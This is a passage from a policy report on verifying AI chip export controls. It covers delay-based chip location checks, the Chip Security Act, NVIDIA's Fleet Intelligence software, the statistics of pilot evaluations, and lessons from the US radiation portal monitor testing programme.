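5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered. It repeats the exchange many times and keeps the fastest reply.
6. The verifier draws a circle of that radius around the server and compares it with the declared site and with any banned territory.

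The conversion takes one line:

r = ½ × t × v

Here t is the round-trip time, v is the signal's speed and r is the radius. The factor of ½ is there because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 ms puts the chip within ½ × 10 × 200 = 1,000 km. A cautious verifier can instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. The same reply then puts the chip within 1,500 km.

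The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables seldom run straight, network equipment adds delays, and signing takes time. If the chip needs 2 ms to sign, signing accounts for 200 km of the 1,000 km.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence. A chip 600 km away can't reply over fibre in less than 6 ms, but it might take 20 ms on a busy line. Extra delay, whether accidental or deliberate, widens the circle in which the chip could be, so it can make the chip look farther away but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one doesn't show whether it is in China, so the verifier should record the result as unresolved and try again.

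Satellite positioning is usually precise to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals often fail inside data centres and are easy to fake. Delay-based methods are far less precise, to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. That is too imprecise to find a stolen server in a city, but it can be enough to tell one country from another. IAPS also distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier task of showing that it isn't in a restricted country, which is all an export check needs.

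### Where the servers go

The table assumes a landmark beside each data centre and gives the longest reply time that would still rule out the chip being in China. The distances are approximate and leave out small islands in the South China Sea.

| Data centre and landmark | Distance to the nearest part of China | Slowest useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms |
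| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

A reply that takes 10 ms is fast enough for the location check in Kuala Lumpur but not in Bangkok. In Hanoi, the chip might take all the time allowed for a reply just to sign it, so inspectors may have to check the chips there instead.

A distant landmark does little to narrow down a chip's location. Tokyo is about 5,300 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur would need at least 53 ms to answer a server in Tokyo. A circle of 5,300 km radius around Tokyo includes nearly all of China.

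O'Gara and colleagues describe combining the distances from several landmark servers to estimate a chip's position, but the nearest server often provides most of the precision. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from the Kuala Lumpur chip after 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km of Singapore. That circle lies inside the 1,000 km circle around Kuala Lumpur, so the slower measurement doesn't narrow the location any further.

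Supporters of the bill sometimes promise more than this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a check that places a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). For that, the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it, which is plausible only if the landmark is very close.

The servers are cheap compared with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100–500 landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, at $25,000 per server per year. Spread over 100,000 chips, the upper figure is $125 per chip per year, about 0.3% of the price of a chip. The summary of the 2024 proposal gives a much lower total, less than $1 million to set up and run a system for several years. That would pay for only about 13 such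 servers for three years, even if the firmware were free, so a buyer should budget from the 2026 figures.

### From a 2024 proposal to NVIDIA's software

The 2024 proposal showed that the method was feasible in theory. It argued that existing chips could probably run the check with only new software, and it illustrated the idea with a case study of Japan and China that used real internet delay data. It left open where to place landmarks, and the case study couldn't show how a working AI chip would perform.

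IAPS thought development might take as little as six months, according to Transformer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the method highly feasible in June 2025, but estimated that development would take two to four years.

By then, or soon after, developers had tried the check on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Transformer reports that one demonstration used ordinary servers from Google's cloud as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could rent much of the network instead of building it. The demonstrations showed that a chip already on the market could identify itself to a remote server and answer a timed challenge. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", and neither they nor Transformer gives the number of chips, the distances or the error rates. The check seems to be at about readiness level 4, a laboratory demonstration.

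NVIDIA announced its monitoring software in December 2025. Customers choose whether to install it, and a small program on each server sends readings such as temperature and power use to a dashboard. The announcement doesn't mention checking locations, but press reports that month said NVIDIA had also built a location check. Outside researchers had worked on the technology before the chip's maker did. By May 2026 the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available.

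The release does not cover the H100s used in the prototypes, because NVIDIA's attestation service excludes them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes a possible substitute for attestation on rented chips that lack it. The method recognises each chip by its physical characteristics and combines this with the distance limit, but its guarantees are weaker. NVIDIA also published no figures on how accurate its location estimates are or how often they are wrong.

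In November 2026 the software stopped being voluntary for some customers. New cloud partners in South-East Asia had to enrol, and on 30 November NVIDIA said it would require all non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use the software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers will use it to verify chips' identity and location for audits by BIS, the US export control agency. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites.

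The announcement gave no start date and didn't explain how the software would establish location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The 100,000 GPUs already enrolled show that operators can install the software widely, but not that it would detect a GPU being moved.

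No version of the check covers chips in transit, because a chip in a crate can't respond to a challenge. Transformer reports that this is when smugglers typically divert chips. The check can still help if the register lists every chip shipped. If an exporter ships 1,000 chips and only 940 have responded after 60 days, investigators have the serial numbers of the other 60 to ask about. Without the register, the results wouldn't show that those 60 chips were missing.

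### Whether proof or deployment should come first

In July 2025, industry bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before it passed any law. Trade associations called the technology untested and wanted it validated "at a global deployment scale" before the rules took effect.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the associations opposed deployment and then cited the lack of it as evidence against the technology. It also notes that NVIDIA has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and argues that chips will keep reaching China while deployment is delayed.

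The industry is right that a few H100 demonstrations can't support a worldwide rule. A method may work well between two research sites and still raise false alarms whenever a cable fails or an operator changes its network. Across millions of chips, even a low rate of false alarms would mean many investigations. NVIDIA's remark doesn't resolve this problem, because a tool can be feasible to develop and still be unreliable.

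But it is unreasonable to require validation at global scale before starting. To validate at that scale, a company would have to do most of what the law would require, and few would do that voluntarily while their competitors did not. Regulators can learn the error rates from several thousand chips at a few well-chosen sites, then expand in stages.

NVIDIA's new requirement also weakens the argument for waiting. NVIDIA is the largest supplier and is now extending the software to customers in many countries, so the deployment the associations wanted to see is under way. However, no one has yet independently measured how well the software works.

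### Fears of remote shutdown and surveillance

Importers worry that a chip that reports its location might also be controlled from abroad. In 2025 the Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors, and should not have them because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company later described its monitoring software as read-only, meaning it can't change a chip's settings, and planned to publish the code of the program that runs on customers' servers.

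This is a good answer for today's software, because a timed challenge doesn't need a kill switch and outside experts can inspect published code. But the 2024 proposal also discusses "region locking", which regulators might require in future. A chip that couldn't verify its location would stop working or lose some of its capability. An importer can't rule this out from the current code alone, because suppliers update software.

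Surveillance is a more immediate concern, though location is probably the least sensitive data involved. A government usually knows which city its data centre is in. NVIDIA's monitoring software also collects power and utilisation readings, which can reveal a large training run. An importer that accepts location checks should therefore ask for a version that sends only the chip's identity, its signed reply and the time.

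At least one importing government wants more disclosure. Gigabyte, a server maker, confirmed that machines found in a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a Malaysian customer. Malaysia's trade minister then urged NVIDIA to reveal more about who was buying its chips, as *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes. A country that loses access to chips because of a few smugglers has its own reason to want a reliable check on where chips are.

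### The Chip Security Act

The bill that prompted much of this dispute entered Congress in May 2025, and a House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The terms below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a revised version filed on 28 June for the annual defence bill.

The Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. A timed check through a landmark server would qualify, as would regular audits at the customer's site, or statements from a reliable company that keeps control of the chips and can account for all of them. The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, which matters because a check that works in Kuala Lumpur may not work in Hanoi. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly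 burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

If the president signed the law on 20 December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

| Time after signing | Date | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 18 July 2027 | Report to Congress on which mechanisms to propose |
| 270 days | 16 September 2027 | Publish draft rules |
| One year | 20 December 2027 | Publish the final rule and require the mechanisms |
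| Two years, then yearly for three years | From 20 December 2028 | Assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms |

The June text says that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (which restricts where a chip will work) or a physical change to the hardware. This is weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A manufacturer could still add one, and the Secretary's other export powers would be unaffected.

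The group also says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But the June text would let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip, and demand the information needed to maintain that record. Importers who care about either point should put it in a contract.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) instead argues that the March version is too weak, because a year is too long to wait and "periodic" audits may be predictable enough for a smuggler to prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the deadlines have become looser since the original bill, which allowed 180 days. The problem with audits is easy to fix, since the Secretary could require them at short notice.

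The March text required reliable mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress. A trial that produced results before mid-July could therefore affect how strict the rule is.

The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include it in the final defence package, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Bloomberg reporter Eastland. Her sources said the text had changed little and expected the package within days. Congress still has to pass the package. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but members were still arguing over other parts of this one, including military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

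### A pilot to test the check

The Secretary will have to decide where a timed check is enough by itself and where inspectors must also visit. A six-month pilot could inform that decision if it started by March. It should use chips that are already installed, because NVIDIA has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of diversion. Hanoi would add a site so close to China that the location check might not work there. With 1,000 chips at each of the four sites and each chip checked once a day, the pilot would collect 736,000 results over 184 days. The pilot would be far short of global scale, but large enough to show what happens during software updates and network faults.

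The evaluators also need some violations to detect. Sending restricted chips to China would be illegal, so they can move chips within a country and treat the new site as forbidden for the test. For example, they could move a server from Hanoi to Ho Chi Minh City, about 1,100 km away, without updating the register. Any reply to the Hanoi landmark would then take at least 11 ms, and the verifier should report that it can't confirm the chips' location. The evaluators would also switch off other chips and lock them in storage while the register listed them as delivered, to test whether anyone follows up when a chip never responds.

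Inspections would independently check the results, but they have to be thorough. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend verifying that the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip sign a message to confirm its serial number.

They also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard to do if the chips were in another country. This should be a small burden. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year because of faults, or four to five per 1,000, and five requests at each site would be about the same number.

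| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | On each day from 1 March to 31 August 2027, every registered chip was outside the territory that the plan treats as forbidden |
| Decision | By December 2027, the Secretary of Commerce decides which regions may rely on timed checks alone |
| Sites | Kuala Lumpur, Singapore, Bangkok and Hanoi, with 1,000 installed chips at each, including some H100s |
| Prover | The data centre operators |
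| Verifier | An independent laboratory that runs two landmarks near each site and compares its results with NVIDIA's |
| Relying party | BIS, with observers from the importing governments |
| Data | Chip identity, signed reply and time; no power or utilisation readings |
| Seeded violations | 30 unreported moves in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, and 30 missing chips across all four sites, on dates the laboratory does not know |
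| Independent checks | Three unannounced visits and five return requests at each site |
| Security test | A separate team tries to defeat the check on isolated equipment, reports the details privately, and publishes only whether it succeeded |
| Expand | At a given site, the laboratory confirms at least 95% of compliant chips every week and raises no more than one false alarm a week; across the pilot, it reports at least 29 of the 30 moves within three days and 29 of the 30 missing chips within two weeks |
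| Change | Detection is good but a site misses its other limits; that region needs inspections as well |
| Stop | Detection falls below either limit, or the security test succeeds and nobody can fix the flaw before the final rule |
| Publication | Interim results by 30 June, before the report to Congress; full results by 30 September |

These pass marks are illustrative. The coverage figure should count every chip at the site, including H100s. Eight landmarks at $25,000 a year each would cost $100,000 for six months. Moving servers and sending inspectors would probably cost more.

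If the check passed in Kuala Lumpur, Singapore and Bangkok, the industry could no longer call it untested, and the Secretary would have good grounds to require it in similar places. If the laboratory couldn't confirm many chips whose reported locations were true, supporters would have to accept that a timed check is only useful for deciding where to send inspectors. If the check failed only in Hanoi, that would be a reason to vary the rule by region, as the June text allows.

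## Measures, sample sizes and error rates

The pension pilot would expand only if the laboratory caught at least 19 of 20 staged model switches. The location pilot requires catching at least 29 of 30 unreported moves. Even with pass marks this high, luck plays a large part in the result because the samples are small. A location check that catches 95% of moves would pass only about 55% of the time, and one that catches 90% would still pass about 18% of the time. A buyer should work out these figures before signing the plan, because it will be hard to agree on a different mark once the results are in.

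### What to measure

A pilot should report eight measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Seeded violations that the check flagged, divided by all seeded violations | Averaging easy and hard violations together |
| False alarm rate | Compliant cases wrongly flagged, divided by all compliant cases | Dividing by the number of flags instead |
| Coverage | Machines, requests or records that the check could examine, divided by all those in the claim | Leaving out older equipment |
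| Time to a result | Time from the event to a verdict the relying party can use | Counting only the computing time |
| Cost per check | All running costs divided by the number of completed checks | Leaving out the cost of investigating false alarms |
| Burden on the prover | Staff hours, lost computing time and slower replies | Asking for an estimate after the pilot ends |
| Information disclosed | A list of what each party learned about the other | Listing only the disclosures in the plan |
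| Decisions changed | What the official intended to do before seeing the results, compared with what the official did | Asking about the original intention afterwards |

The team has to report the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, because a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Karvonen and colleagues compared their detectors at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. With two of the three models they tried, the detectors caught large changes, such as quantizing the model to 4 bits, after 100–500 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000–5,000 tokens.

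The results also depended on the hardware. With the third model, the honest runs came from two generations of chip and varied so much that the method couldn't reliably detect a small change in the temperature setting. It could when the supplier and verifier used the same equipment. A ministry that runs its pilot at a data centre with uniform hardware should therefore expect a lower detection rate at one with mixed hardware.

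### Why counting tests is not enough

GAO separates a programme's outputs, the products and services it delivers, from its outcomes, the results of those services. Participants, installed devices and completed tests are outputs, as are the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot and the 100,000 GPUs in NVIDIA's monitoring service.

A million passes in a row could mean that every supplier was honest or that the check was broken. The only way to tell is to include cases that ought to fail. The 736,000 results planned for the location pilot would therefore reveal little about detection without its 60 seeded violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of medical trials that report no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

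Counts are still useful for judging whether a check is practical. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) recommends looking at participation and completion rates for this purpose. If operators at one site complete only 40% of the checks, the procedure is probably too much trouble for them, however accurate it is.

### What a perfect score supports

Suppose the laboratory catches all 30 unreported moves. If the check really misses a share m of such moves, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)³⁰. At a miss rate of 10%, that chance is about 4%. Setting it to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

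m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer. After n tests without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 10% for 30 tests. It takes 60 tests without a miss to lower this limit to 5%, and 300 to lower it to 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the limit for 30 tests is about 14%.

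The true miss rate may be lower than this limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule can give a higher rate for an unobserved side effect than the true one. A check that caught all 30 moves may miss only 1%, but 30 tests are too few to show it.

The usual formula for a margin of error is ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size. For a score of 100%, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula understated uncertainty even with 100 test questions. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for a score of 30 out of 30, and from 76% to 99%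 for 19 out of 20.

The ministry should test its business case against the lower figure of 76%. It expected the new check to raise the detection of model switches from 60% to 95%, a gain worth £140,000 a year. A rise to only 76% would be worth £64,000 a year, barely more than the £60,000 the check costs, so a score of 19 out of 20 is just good enough for this decision.

### Violations that a cheat would choose

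An average detection rate can hide poor performance on one kind of switch. Suppose ten of the 20 staged switches are to a much smaller model and ten are to a lower-precision copy of the right one. If the laboratory catches all ten switches to the smaller model and six of the ten to the lower-precision copy, its average is 80%. A supplier who knows this will use the lower-precision copy, for which the detection rate is only 60%.

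Nuclear inspectors plan for this kind of choice. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain how the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its chance of detecting a theft. The agency combines the chance of selecting a tampered item with the chance that a measurement reveals the tampering. A thief can take a lot from a few items or a little from many, so the agency reports the lowest detection probability across these options.

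In one invented but realistic example, inspectors take 137 measurements from a stock of 1,800 uranium cylinders of three kinds. They would have only an 11.2% chance of catching a thief who split the theft between two of the kinds.

An AI pilot should likewise report each kind of violation separately and judge the check by the worst result. With only 20 switches, it is better to test two plausible kinds of violation ten times each than ten kinds twice each.

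### How many records to check

Similar arithmetic applies when a verifier audits records. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly matters once it is large, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million records as for 100,000. The chance is slightly higher for a small set because the verifier doesn't check the same record twice. With ten false records among 1,000, it is about 97%.

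The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it selects. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for inspecting imported plants, warns against assuming perfect detection and gives the example of an inspector with an 80% chance of finding a pest on an infested item. If a verifier has the same chance of recognising a false record, 300 checks will find at least one only 91% of the time, and the verifier will need 373 checks to reach 95%.

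The formula also assumes that the records are complete, since checking a log cannot reveal work that the supplier left out. The pilot therefore needs a separate test of completeness, such as comparing the declared work with network traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. A verifier could then draw its sample from the manufacturer's records instead of a list written by the owner, although chips already in use would be harder to cover.

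Inspectors may prefer to pick records that look suspicious. The plant inspection standard allows this kind of targeted selection for finding pests, but not for drawing statistical conclusions. A verifier could check 300 random records and 50 suspicious ones, and report the results separately.

### Why most flags may be false

Suppose somebody diverts 50 chips out of 10,000. A location check detects 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

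| | Diverted chips | Compliant chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 199 | About 247 |
| Not flagged | 2.5 | 9,751 | About 9,753 |
| All | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

About 48 of the 247 flags, or roughly one in five, are real. The check is still valuable, because an investigator who picked chips at random would find a diverted one only once in 200 attempts. But if each flag takes a day to investigate, one round of checks creates about a year's work for one person.

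Transformer describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that BIS might struggle to interpret even accurate location data without more context. These are reasons to base the limit on false alarms on the number of flags investigators can handle.

If a second check's errors are independent of the first's, running it on the flagged chips will leave about 45 real flags and four false ones. But if an unusual network route caused the first false alarm, repeating the same test will probably cause another. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as asking the owner to send in the chip.

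A pilot can hide this problem by including too many violations. If half the cases contain seeded violations, 98% of the flags will be real, even though the check is no more accurate. The team should recalculate this share using a realistic estimate of how common violations are in normal use.

Measuring a low false alarm rate also takes many honest cases. Suppose the pension laboratory gives one verdict a day for 91 days, and 20 of those days include a staged switch. Two false alarms in the remaining 71 days, the most the plan allows, would give a rate of 2.8%. The Wilson interval runs from about 0.8% to 9.7%, so the ministry could expect anything from three to 35 false alarms a year.

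### Tests that are not independent

These calculations treat each test as a separate piece of evidence. But chips at one site share cables, firmware and staff, so when one fails a check, others may fail for the same reason. Statisticians describe this with the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if chips at the same site are no more alike than chips at different sites, and 1 if all the chips at a site always give the same result. With m chips at each site, the design effect is:

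DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of chips by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent chips that would provide the same amount of information. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that ρ is usually between 0 and 0.2, though it varies widely. The location pilot's team would have to start with a guess, say 0.05.

At that value, 1,000 chips at each of four sites provide about as much information as 78 independent chips. Increasing the number to 10,000 per site would raise this effective sample size only to 80, but spreading the original 4,000 chips over 40 sites would raise it to about 670. Extra money should therefore go towards more sites rather than more chips per site.

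Daily checks on the same chip add little information, because a chip that passed on Monday will probably pass on Tuesday. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of related results like these on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, tripled once he allowed for questions sharing a passage, so the test had an effective sample size of about 1,000. On another test, the standard error rose by 10%. *evalci* (2026) describes software for comparing language models that handles such data by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single answers.

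Tests by one team can also be too alike. Suppose the team stages 30 violations using three methods, and each method either always gets past the check or never does. Catching all 30 then counts as only three independent successes, and the true miss rate could be as high as 63%. Real tests will seldom be this extreme, but a second team with different ideas may still provide more information than another 30 attempts by the first.

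Statistical corrections don't work well with only four sites. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard adjustment for grouped data gave unreliable intervals when samples were small. The team should report each site separately and not quote one error rate for the whole region.

### Choosing a comparison

A check that catches 29 out of 30 violations may not be worth buying if existing audits would catch 28. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's guide to evaluation, uses "counterfactual" for what would have happened without the intervention. A pilot can estimate the counterfactual in three ways.

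To compare the new check with current practice, the ministry can run its usual audits alongside it without showing the auditors its results. Suppose the new check catches 29 of 30 violations and the audits catch 18, with 12 caught only by the new check and one only by the audits. Two equally good methods would differ this much only about once in 300 trials, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for language models because both models answer the same easy and hard questions.

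A pilot should compare recomputation with a cheaper procedural check as well as with doing nothing. In the pension service, each extra percentage point of detection is worth £4,000 a year. Suppose recomputation catches 95% of switches for £60,000 a year, while surprise inspections catch 85% for £15,000. The extra ten points are worth £40,000 but cost £45,000, so the ministry should choose the inspections. If the pilot had compared recomputation only with doing nothing, the ministry would probably have bought recomputation.

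In a **staged introduction**, all the sites begin with current practice and then adopt the new check one after another, in random order. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) recommends this when an organisation can't start everywhere at once or expects the change to do more good than harm. It is useful for measuring effects on staff time or the speed of the service. If a firmware update slows every site in May, the sites that haven't yet adopted the check will slow down too, so the team can separate the update's effect from the check's.

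*Designs and methods for implementation research* adds that a staged start spreads the work over time. But four sites can start in only 24 orders, so even the clearest possible pattern would occur by chance one time in 24. The design is therefore better at detecting large effects than small ones.

### Questions that more tests cannot answer

A small pilot cannot establish that a check would resist a well-funded state. Staged violations test the check only against attacks that the evaluators thought of, and a state could find a different attack and save it for when it mattered. Even 3,000 staged violations wouldn't solve this problem, because the rule of three applies only if future violations resemble the staged ones.

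A much weaker adversary can also undermine a check. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures how unlikely a supplier's tokens are, on average, according to the reference model. It became little better than chance once the supplier adjusted the temperature to bring that average back to normal. Their own method withstood this trick, but that doesn't show how it would fare against untested ones. To judge whether a check could resist a state, experts would need to analyse the design and attack it over a long period. Even then, they couldn't honestly express their confidence as a percentage.

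Small pilots can't measure very rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms affect fewer than one check in a million, a team would need three million independent honest checks without a false alarm.

### Turning the measures into exit criteria

The pension plan already has pass marks for detection and false alarms, but the team may change the check and continue if it meets either mark. The team could therefore continue even if the check caught only three of the 20 switches, as long as it raised no false alarms. The table below closes this gap and adds limits for the other measures. The figures are illustrative.

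| Measure | Expand | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 19 of 20 switches | 15–18 | 14 or fewer |
| False alarms | No more than 2 in 71 honest days | 3–7 | 8 or more |
| Coverage | Complete records for at least 99.5% of requests at each data centre | At least 95% at each | Below 95% at either |
| Time to a result | 90% of verdicts within 5 working days | 90% within 15 working days | Slower than this |
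| Cost per check | Up to £25 | Up to £58 | More than £58 |
| Burden on the supplier | Up to 5 staff days a month, with replies no more than 2% slower | Up to 10 staff days, with replies no more than 5% slower | Above either limit |
| Information disclosed | Nothing beyond what the plan allows | One minor leak, since fixed | A leak of model weights, or repeated leaks of personal data |
| Decisions changed | The ministry acts on every flag within 5 working days | It acts on every flag, but some late | It ignores a flag |

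The decision depends on the worst result, and missing the "expand" thresholds for both detection and false alarms still means stopping. Any change must also stay within the plan's £50,000 limit.

Three of the limits need explaining. A check that catches 14 switches is hard to distinguish from existing checks, which should catch about 12. A coverage limit of 98% would be too low, because the missing 2% of requests could make the supplier's 99% claim false. The ministry would test 2,400 invented applications a year, which would cost £60,000 at £25 each. At £58 each, they would cost about £140,000, which is all the check is expected to be worth.

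The ministry should publish this table before April, along with the number of tests and the date they end. HM Treasury (2026) now expects government evaluators to register their plans in advance, in proportion to the size of the project. Its *Magenta Book Transparency Annex* lists stopping data collection early as one way to manipulate results. Repeating a trial until it succeeds has a similar effect. A check that catches 90% of switches on average has a 39% chance of catching at least 19 out of 20 in one trial. If the team ran three trials and reported only the best, the chance would rise to 77%.

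## Independent testing and the decision to expand, change or stop

Fixing pass marks in advance does little good if the supplier chooses the conditions of the test. Suppose the pension supplier chose all 20 staged switches and each time substituted a model a tenth of the size. The laboratory would probably catch them all. The check would then go into service without anyone knowing whether it could detect a lower-precision copy of the right model.

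This can happen without bad faith. A tool's makers naturally want to adjust it before a test, repair it when it breaks and repeat a run that went wrong. That is good engineering during development, but an evaluation run this way measures how well the tool works with its makers' help. The American government made this mistake when testing equipment for detecting smuggled nuclear material, and its auditors documented what followed in unusual detail.

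### The radiation portal monitors

Nearly all trucks at American land crossings and containers at American seaports pass through radiation portal monitors, large fixed detectors operated by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The monitors detect radiation but can't identify its source, so harmless cargo such as granite or kitty litter sets them off. A truck that triggers an alarm goes to a secondary inspection, where it passes through another monitor and an officer checks it with a handheld device that can identify the source.

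Officials wanted a new machine, the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP), to detect radiation and identify its source in one step, so fewer harmless trucks would need a second inspection. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) follows the programme to its end. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began the programme in 2005 and expected to spend $2–3 billion on it. Small trials in 2004 and 2005 had given mixed results. In the second, the new monitor detected threats no better than the old one but raised fewer alarms over harmless cargo.

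Congress barred full-scale purchases of the portals until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". DNDO, the office developing and buying the portals, also tested them. It tested three companies' portals at the Nevada Test Site in February and March 2007, working to a deadline because it had scheduled the certification for 26 June.

Aloise and Rhodes (2007), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, testified to Congress for the audit office that DNDO's test methods were biased. Before the formal tests, DNDO held dry runs and dress rehearsals with almost all the materials it would use in them, and let the contractors adjust their software to recognise those materials, an opportunity they would not have with real smuggled material. The contractors also stayed on site during the formal tests to repair their machines and check the quality of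 the data.

The tests were also too easy. A smuggler can hide nuclear material among harmless goods that give off radiation. In November 2006, scientists from the national laboratories warned that the goods DNDO planned to use were too weakly radioactive to hide anything. DNDO replied that it couldn't get stronger ones before the certification deadline. It also said its goods matched the average emissions of cargo at a New York terminal, but a smuggler would presumably choose cargo with emissions well above the average.

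The comparison with existing equipment was unfair too. When a handheld device gives an unclear reading, customs officers normally send the data to specialists. DNDO left this step out, which probably made the existing system look worse than it was.

DNDO ran some blind tests with 12 combinations of materials, which it said neither its testing officials nor the contractors knew beforehand. But some of the nuclear materials were the same ones used to calibrate the portals every day, and DNDO hadn't asked the US standards agency, NIST, how many runs it needed for a meaningful result. Aloise and Rhodes concluded that the Nevada exercise was a demonstration under controlled conditions, and recommended giving any further testing to a group outside the buying programme. In 2008 GAO found that DNDO's report on another phase of testing did not fully disclose the limits of the results.

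### How the portals performed at ports

In July 2008 the department, DNDO and CBP agreed on what would count as a significant improvement. For example, the new portals had to detect nuclear material at least as well as the old ones, and send at least 80% fewer trucks to secondary inspection when the only radiation came from natural sources. Testing improved, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009). However, Biesecker reported in the trade publication *Defense Daily* that DNDO left out heavier shielding because neither system could detect threats through it. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to save effort when comparing two systems, but officials also need to know where both fail.

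CBP, whose officers would have to use the portals, ran the field tests at two seaports and two land crossings. It made three attempts.

| Test | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2009 | Primary and secondary inspection | The new portals sent more trucks to secondary inspection than the old ones; CBP suspended the test after about two weeks |
| July–August 2009 | The same, with software that needed a stronger signal to raise an alarm | About 70% fewer trucks went to secondary inspection, short of the required 80%; one failure shut a portal down |
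| October–November 2010 | Secondary inspection only | The portals failed 6 of 10 criteria; some would not start in the morning or run for a full day, and false alarms held up traffic |

A 70% reduction may not have been enough, because most of the remaining alarms in the second test falsely indicated material for a nuclear weapon, and each required a thorough search. If the old monitors had stopped 1,000 harmless trucks, the new ones would have stopped about 300, and more than 150 of those would have been suspected of carrying bomb material. Officers who saw many such alarms might also start to doubt a real one.

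The shutdown was more worrying because the portal stopped screening cargo without alerting the officer. If CBP had not also been running its old monitors, the officer would have let unscreened trucks into the country. An AI check can fail in the same way if its dashboard shows a pass whenever there is no alert. In the pension pilot, the contract manager should receive a verdict every day and treat a missing one as a failed check until somebody explains it.

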